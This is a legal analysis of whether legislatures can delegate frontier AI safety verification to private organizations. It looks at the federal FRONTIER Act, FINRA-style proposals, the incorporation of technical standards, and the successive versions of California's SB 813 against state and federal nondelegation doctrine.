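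Both the licensing decision and the assessments depend on "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Federal pesticide law has long required an agency to strike a similar balance, and the bill's standard would probably also pass the lenient intelligible-principle test. The standard governs whether an IVO gets or keeps a license, but no clause makes it a violation for a developer to fall short of it.

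This definition makes an odd safety rule because it allows more danger the more useful a model is. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion a year in benefits but, even with its safeguards, has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes easily, even if another safeguard costing $1 million would halve the risk.

Another problem is that the definition lists the harms that count as catastrophic but does not specify which benefits count, whose benefits count, or how to compare profits with deaths. An IVO would have to make those choices first, and two IVOs could make them differently for competing developers. The Under Secretary could fix this by including a common method in the minimum requirements, but it would be safer for Congress to require one. How much weight to give possible mass deaths is a policy choice,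 and the case for private verifiers rests on their technical knowledge.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for holding developers and verifiers to the same public standard while letting verifiers compete on methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes that it licenses verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Both points are fair, but they depend on an Under Secretary who can tell good methods from bad ones. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that the July text creates the Under Secretary's position in one line of its definitions section, then gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write most of the regulations.

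Representative Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Drafters who use the bill should check whether rejecting a recommendation has become a violation, because that would change much of the analysis.

### Who pays the verifier

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law & AI essay in AI Frontiers, criticizes these proposals because developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them, so a strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one. The essay instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the danger.

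The private nondelegation doctrine does little to prevent lenient verification, because its cases protect companies from private regulators that are too harsh or favor a competitor. A developer with a lenient verifier has no reason to sue, and members of the public would struggle to show that the leniency had injured them. Congress therefore has to address lenient verification in the statute.

The July bill does so only in part. It tells the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules and requires each IVO to show its independence from the industry. It forbids developers to make payment for a separate compliance audit depend on the result, but it has no such ban for IVO assessments. It also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. An IVO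 can lose its license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, but the damage may already have happened by then.

Mandatory insurance could also raise a delegation question. If the law barred uninsured developers from releasing models and only one insurer offered coverage, its refusal to insure a developer would work much like a private veto over release. Creating a government insurer of last resort, or letting an agency waive the requirement, would reduce that risk.

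### A FINRA for AI

Some proposals would give a private body much more authority. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have all backed some form of "FINRA for AI", according to Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. Leading developers would submit their models for testing before release and monitoring afterwards. In the version Morgan quotes from Mark Thomas, a supporter, membership is compulsory and the industry funds the organization. The organization enforces its own rules, which have the force of law, but a government agency can direct it or veto its actions. Developers can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

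In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas sets out the case for using private experts (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). The argument is that the government knows less about AI than the laboratories do, its procedures are too slow for the technology, and its institutions are poorly suited to the research needed to improve safety testing. Other countries might also trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the US government. Frazier calls this argument serious but incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may underestimate.

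The private nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress can give a private AI organization. Under *Adkins*, the organization could propose rules for an agency to approve or change. *Alpine* suggests that it could not expel a developer or force a model off the market before the agency had a chance to review the decision. Due process is a second limit. In 2016 the District of Columbia Circuit held that Congress could not let Amtrak help write rules for the freight railroads it competes with for use of the tracks, because Amtrak had a commercial interest in the result. An AI organization run by three or four leading laboratories would invite the same objection from smaller developers. Giving the organization's board an independent majority would help, as would having the agency decide disputed rules afresh.

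Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, makes a separate argument based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, and better supervision would not fully answer it. Under the clause, the President nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them, while Congress may let the President, a court or a department head appoint inferior ones. FINRA examines brokers, enforces federal law and writes regulations, yet nobody appointed its officials in any of these ways. The foundation argued in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC* that this makes FINRA unconstitutional, and Morgan concludes that an AI version would be too.

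One reply is that FINRA's staff hold no government office, because they work for a private corporation and the SEC decides which of FINRA's rules become binding. This works fairly well for rules but less well for investigations and penalties, which FINRA begins on its own. It also raises the private nondelegation problem again, because the more FINRA insists that it is private, the harder it is to justify its power to punish.

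A more reliable reply is to change who makes the appointments. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the health secretary could appoint a panel of outside medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive services health insurers must cover without charge. The Court classed the experts as inferior officers because the secretary can remove them at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. Congress could set up an AI board in the same way, with the Commerce Secretary appointing its members. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, whom the Secretary would appoint, probably qualifies as an inferior officer too, though the bill should explicitly allow the Secretary to review licensing decisions.

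A board whose members the Secretary can dismiss is less independent and much closer to an ordinary agency, and foreign governments may trust it no more than they trust the US government. But it could still hire experts and charge the industry for its work. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reaches a similar position on policy grounds. It recommends that the government set the standards and, at first, also check compliance, because no private market for that work exists yet. Approved private assessors could gradually take over the checking, and the government would keep the power to act if they failed.

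### Technical standards

A government can also use private expertise by citing a document that experts have already written and so giving it legal force, which is called incorporation by reference. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 generally requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where they are practical and consistent with the law.

An agency can safely adopt a fixed edition of a private standard because it can read the text and take public comments before it decides, so the legal force comes from the agency's own decision. If a rule instead adopts a standard "as amended from time to time", the private body can later change people's legal duties without any official's approval. That resembles the private delegation struck down in *Carter Coal*, although a court might tolerate it for minor technical details.

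Federal agencies generally cannot adopt future editions of a standard automatically in their regulations. Under 1 CFR part 51, the Director of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation by reference, and the approval covers only the edition named. The agency must identify that edition precisely, summarize it for the public and explain how affected people can get a copy. To adopt a later edition, it must amend the regulation. These rules do not bind Congress, so a statute could still adopt future editions automatically, but the statute itself would then be open to constitutional challenge.

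The two best-known AI standards that federal law could use raise different issues. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, so using it would not give power to a private body. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from two private international standards organizations whose members include China's national standards body. A law that automatically adopted its future editions would give foreign institutions a say in American law. ISO and IEC also sell the standard, so an agency would have to make sure that developers and the public could read it. Both documents mainly describe how to manage risk and set no limit on how much is acceptable, so an agency that required developers to follow them would still need its own safety limits.

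Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could name a particular edition of a technical standard in the minimum requirements for IVO assessments. To keep the rule current, Congress could add: "Within 90 days after publication of a new edition, the Under Secretary shall propose to adopt it, adopt it with changes, or explain why the existing edition should remain in force." This would be slower than automatic adoption, but a public official would have to take responsibility for each change.

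### From safest to riskiest

| Arrangement | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A private body reports to an agency, which decides | The phone fund; IVOs in the July FRONTIER Act | Valid |
| An agency adopts a fixed edition of a private standard | A rule citing ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Valid if the agency has authority over the subject |
| An SRO proposes rules that an agency must approve and can change | *Adkins*; the amended horseracing law | Probably valid, though an Appointments Clause challenge is possible |
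| A private body imposes penalties that an agency reviews later | The horseracing authority's fines | Disputed, and weaker if the harm is irreversible |
| Future editions of a private standard bind automatically | "ISO/IEC 42001, as amended" | Risky, especially for important duties |
| Private rules or vetoes bind without agency approval | *Carter Coal*; an IVO certificate required for release, with no appeal | Probably invalid |

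A proposal in the lower half of the table can usually move up if an agency must decide before the private body's action takes effect. This need not cause a dangerous delay. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that Commerce could issue a provisional order against a model based on a preliminary determination. A verifier could report a danger, and an official could halt the model the same day and make the full finding later.

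## State constitutions and California's SB 813

States have passed AI laws faster than Congress, and the federal nondelegation doctrine does not bind them because Article I does not address how a state divides its own powers. In *Highland Farms Dairy v. Agnew* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court treated that division as a question for the state. The limits on delegation by a state legislature come from the state's constitution, and some state courts enforce them much more strictly than others.

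The Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause restricts state laws that let private parties control other people's rights. In 1928 the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbors block a home for poor elderly people by withholding their consent. The neighbors could refuse out of selfishness or whim, and no official could overrule them. A state law that let one AI company veto a competitor's model would have the same defect.

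### California's test

California's constitution expressly separates legislative, executive and judicial power. In *Salmon Trollers Marketing Assn. v. Fullerton* (1981), the California Court of Appeal explained that when the legislature delegates power, courts ask whether it kept control of the fundamental policy decisions and whether the procedure adequately protects the people affected. According to another appellate opinion, quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, the legislature should settle crucial issues whenever it has the "time, information and competence" to do so. Under these standards, the legislature could delegate technical questions about AI, but probably not the question of how much danger the public should accept.

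The leading case is *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), in which the Supreme Court of California considered a proposed Alhambra ordinance that would have set firefighters' salaries at no less than the average paid by the city and county of Los Angeles. Other governments would therefore have controlled Alhambra's firefighter wages. The court upheld this arrangement because adopting the ordinance would itself settle the policy, which was equal pay. The arrangement also had a safeguard, because Los Angeles had to pay its own firefighters whatever wages it set and so had no reason to set them too high.

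In *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), the same court upheld a law under which a mediator can propose the terms of a first contract when a farm and a union cannot agree. The legislature had listed factors for the mediator to consider, and both the board and the courts could review the result.

The nearest precedent for AI verification is *Monsanto v. OEHHA* (2018). California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986, requiring businesses to warn people about chemicals known to cause cancer. The state's list of these chemicals must include substances that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, a World Health Organization body based in France, identifies as causing cancer in humans or animals. In 2015 the agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and Monsanto sued to keep it off the list. The Court of Appeal ruled against the company,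 reasoning that the voters had made the policy decision to warn people about carcinogens and that the agency only supplied scientific findings, which it reached by its own procedures and for its own purposes.

California law can therefore give effect to the future decisions of an outside body, even a foreign one. But Los Angeles and the cancer agency both had their own reasons to decide carefully. Unlike an AI verifier paid by the developers it certifies, neither had a client who wanted a particular result in California.

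SB 813 may be closer to the scheme in *Bayside Timber Co. v. Board of Supervisors* (1971). California had let panels dominated by the timber industry write logging rules without giving them adequate standards. The Court of Appeal held that this violated both the state and federal constitutions.

California courts rarely strike down laws for improper delegation. SCOCAblog's *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine* calls the state's nondelegation doctrine "moribund" and argues that courts recite the test without applying it rigorously. Anyone challenging an AI law on this ground would therefore need a clear case.

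### Texas and Pennsylvania

Texas courts examine private delegations more closely than delegations to public agencies. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court considered a private foundation that ran a program to eliminate a cotton pest and charged growers for it. The court struck the arrangement down after weighing eight factors:

- whether a public body meaningfully reviews the private body's actions
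- whether the people affected have a voice in its decisions
- whether it applies the law to individuals as well as making rules
- whether it has a financial or other personal interest that conflicts with its public role
- whether it can define crimes or impose criminal penalties
- how narrow its power is in duration, extent and subject
- whether it has special qualifications for the task
- whether the legislature gave it adequate standards

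Pennsylvania's main case concerns incorporation by reference. A 1996 law told doctors to rate injured workers' impairments under the "most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA). A worker rated below 50 percent could lose benefits after 500 more weeks. The guide was then in its fourth edition, but it was in its sixth by the time a doctor examined Mary Ann Protz. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the provision. The legislature had given the AMA no policy to follow, so the AMA could have made the ratings as generous or as harsh as it liked. The AMA also had no duty to hold hearings or take public comments.

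The legislature responded in 2018 by naming the sixth edition and its printing date, and Pennsylvania courts upheld the new law. A state AI statute that required compliance with "the latest edition" of ISO/IEC 42001 would be open to the same challenge in Pennsylvania. It would have a better chance in California after *Monsanto*, although the cancer finding in that case mainly reported a fact, whereas a management standard sets duties. California agencies have less freedom than the legislature because they must identify by title and date any document they incorporate into a regulation.

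### SB 813 as a liability shield

Amendments to Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 greatly changed its delegation risk. As introduced in February 2025, the bill dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March McNerney replaced the whole text with a plan for private multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) to certify AI models and applications.

Under SB 813, an organization would apply to the state attorney general for designation as a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO), submitting a plan for auditing developers. The attorney general would decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", based on the applicant's staff, methods and independence, but could not modify the plan. If an MRO had certified a model before it caused harm, certification would be a defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases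 of intentional misconduct.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either the company or the developer. The attorney general could revoke the MRO's designation, but that would not compensate the family.

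This version would have been the most vulnerable under California's test. The legislature had named the harms to prevent and said that developers should use "heightened care" and follow best practices. But it left a private body to decide how much risk was acceptable, and that decision would have determined whether an injured person could recover damages. The safeguards were also weak, since MROs would have audited their own independence and the bill gave the public no way to contest a certificate.

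A defender of SB 813 could point out that no developer had to seek certification and that legislatures have broad power to limit injury claims. The attorney general could also reject a plan, or revoke a designation if a certified model caused "significant harm". That might have been enough for California's lenient courts to uphold the bill, but probably not for Texas courts. Although MROs would have been well qualified and unable to punish crimes, most of the other *Boll Weevil* factors counted against them.

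Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, essentially made a delegation argument, telling the committee that the bill did not give the attorney general "sufficient legislative direction" for judging risk mitigation or independence from industry. They wrote that legislators should supply clearer definitions before handing such decisions to private entities. They also read the bill as requiring at least one designation even if no applicant was good enough. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, similarly said that terms such as "acceptable mitigation of risk" lacked objective criteria.

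A group of academics and civil society experts replied that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies. They argued that independent experts could keep standards current while still answering to government leaders. As with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, this argument supports letting private experts choose testing methods, but not letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. Fathom, which sponsored the bill and hoped to become an MRO, later described a better division of labor in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, with government setting the outcomes and private organizations verifying that AI systems achieve them. The March bill left much of the work of setting outcomes to the MROs.

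### The presumption of due care

At the committee's hearing on April 29, 2025, McNerney accepted amendments that fixed part of the problem. Certification would create only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used due care and would no longer protect companies that deployed a model. The attorney general would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for MRO plans and rules on conflicts of interest.

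The amendment left the presumption with little effect in most cases, because a person suing for negligence normally has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and under the amended text that evidence could overcome the presumption. Certification might still have mattered in unusual cases, such as when a developer had broken a safety law and a court would otherwise presume negligence. The amendment also moved the decision about liability from the MRO back to the court, which is a strong safeguard.

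The regulations helped less with the other half of California's test. A public official would now set minimum requirements for every plan. But the legislature still had not told that official how much risk to allow, and the ban on modifying plans remained, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The committee held the bill on May 23, which stopped it for the year.

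### From private plans to public standards

McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 and dropped the presumption. A new state commission would designate the private bodies, now called IVOs. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that one part of the delegation became more explicit. Each applicant had to submit its own "proposed definition of acceptable levels of risk". The commission could accept or reject the applicant's plan but not change it, and it could set minimum requirements but no longer had to.

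The January version would have been the easiest to challenge on constitutional grounds if certification had still been a defense to liability. Certification no longer affected liability, so an IVO's definition mattered mostly to customers and insurers. TechNet, a technology trade group, correctly complained that the framework lacked "clear incentives", but that lack also made it less vulnerable to such a challenge. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) mistakenly reported that IVOs could adopt regulations. That power belonged to the commission under the January version, so the bill's text is the better source for assessing it.

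By July, the bill had the state write the standards itself. A seven-member commission would publish minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. The bill listed factors for the advanced standards, including a system's intended purpose, the people it affects, and the likelihood and severity of harm. The list resembled the one that helped the mediation law survive in *Gerawan*. Two of the seven members would come from AI businesses, so industry would not control the commission as it had controlled the panels in *Bayside Timber*. Failure to meet a standard would not by itself make anyone liable.

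The Chamber of Commerce still had a procedural objection, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) treated as serious. The bill did not specify whether the commission had to follow California's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment and makes regulations open to judicial review. Even voluntary standards can become hard to ignore if courts, insurers or other agencies begin to rely on them. The committee's analysis suggested tying their adoption to the Act. That would have strengthened the safeguards with little added burden, since the Act already bars agencies, in most cases, from enforcing general rules they have not adopted as regulations.

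### What Newsom signed

In August Sen. Jerry McNerney removed the commission and both sets of standards from the bill. The Assembly passed the final version 67–6 on August 30, and the Senate agreed 39–0 the same day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9 together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Newsom also called on the federal government to adopt "robust, national regulations", in a statement quoted in Ramos's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1.

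The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. IVOs may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but payment cannot depend on the result. The July FRONTIER Act lacks this protection for its IVO assessments. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

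The enacted text, available through GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop or deploy AI. The text is more reliable than GovBuddy's summary, which still describes the abandoned commission.

| Version | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Legal effect of private approval | Delegation risk in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Mostly the MRO, in a plan the attorney general cannot modify | Defense to most injury claims | Substantial |
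| May 2025 | The MRO, above a floor the attorney general sets | Rebuttable presumption of due care | Moderate |
| January 2026 | The IVO, if the commission accepts its plan | None in the bill | Low |
| July 2026 | A public commission, using listed factors | Evidence only | Low |
| September 2026 (law) | No one sets a binding level | Evidence only | Very low |

The law easily passes California's test because private bodies decide almost nothing that binds anyone. The risk of failing it would rise if the legislature later required certain developers to pass an IVO's assessment. Each IVO's methods would then help determine who could release a model, and the present law sets no safety level for IVOs to test for.

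The evidence clause also needs revision. Under it, an audit performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI. Courts keep the final decision, so the clause creates little delegation risk. But the August amendments removed the agency's duty to publish standards for AI systems and left only a duty to publish requirements and criteria for IVOs, so it is unclear which standards would count. The clause also doesn't require that the system did well in the audit. A better version would be: "An audit is evidence of reasonable care only if it found that the system met a safety standard that the agency had adopted by regulation and identified by date."

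It is not clear whether anyone has sued over SB 813. A developer would have trouble showing that a voluntary program had harmed it, especially before the agency designates any IVOs. But California lets taxpayers challenge illegal public spending without showing a personal injury, so a case is possible. The delegation claim would be weak.

There is also some confusion about whether the bill passed. The AI Frontiers essay on mandatory insurance reports that SB 813 "failed this session". That is true of the 2025 design the essay describes, with the attorney general and the liability shield. The essay probably treats the whole bill as dead because of when it was written. It was online by August 11, while the bill was on the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where many bills die. The committee released the bill two days later.

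### Connecticut and Illinois

Connecticut enacted an AI law in spring 2026 that gives verification more legal weight than California does. Under a multiyear pilot, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. AI Frontiers reports that their certification would help companies in court but not fully shield them from liability. The May 2025 version of SB 813 took roughly the same approach, but the Connecticut pilot's limited scope gives it added protection against a delegation challenge. Connecticut's courts ask whether a law declares a policy and gives primary standards or an intelligible principle for carrying it out. The pilot's main delegation risk therefore depends on how much a certificate helps a defendant and whether the department, or only the IVO, decides what a company must do to earn one.

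Illinois took the opposite approach to California with SB 315, which makes audits compulsory. The bill covers large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker had signaled that he would sign it. An Illinois bill becomes law if the governor does not act within 60 days of receiving it, so SB 315 should now be law unless Pritzker vetoed it, though its status needs confirming before it is cited.

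Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 report their findings and recommendations, and the state attorney general can see the reports. Since an auditor cannot punish a developer or stop a release, most of the usual objections to private power do not apply. The difficulty is that SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, the first part of that phrase refers to rules that a private accounting body writes and revises. If a court thought Illinois had adopted those rules with all their future changes, SB 315 would somewhat resemble the law in *Protz*.

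A court would more likely read the phrase as requiring professional competence and decide what that entails. That reading would avoid most of the delegation problem but leave auditors with little guidance. The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" in a letter on AB 1405, and financial auditing rules do not cover how to test safeguards against a biological attack. Illinois could keep the annual audit and have a state agency adopt a specific edition of an AI auditing standard by regulation, with public comment on each new edition.
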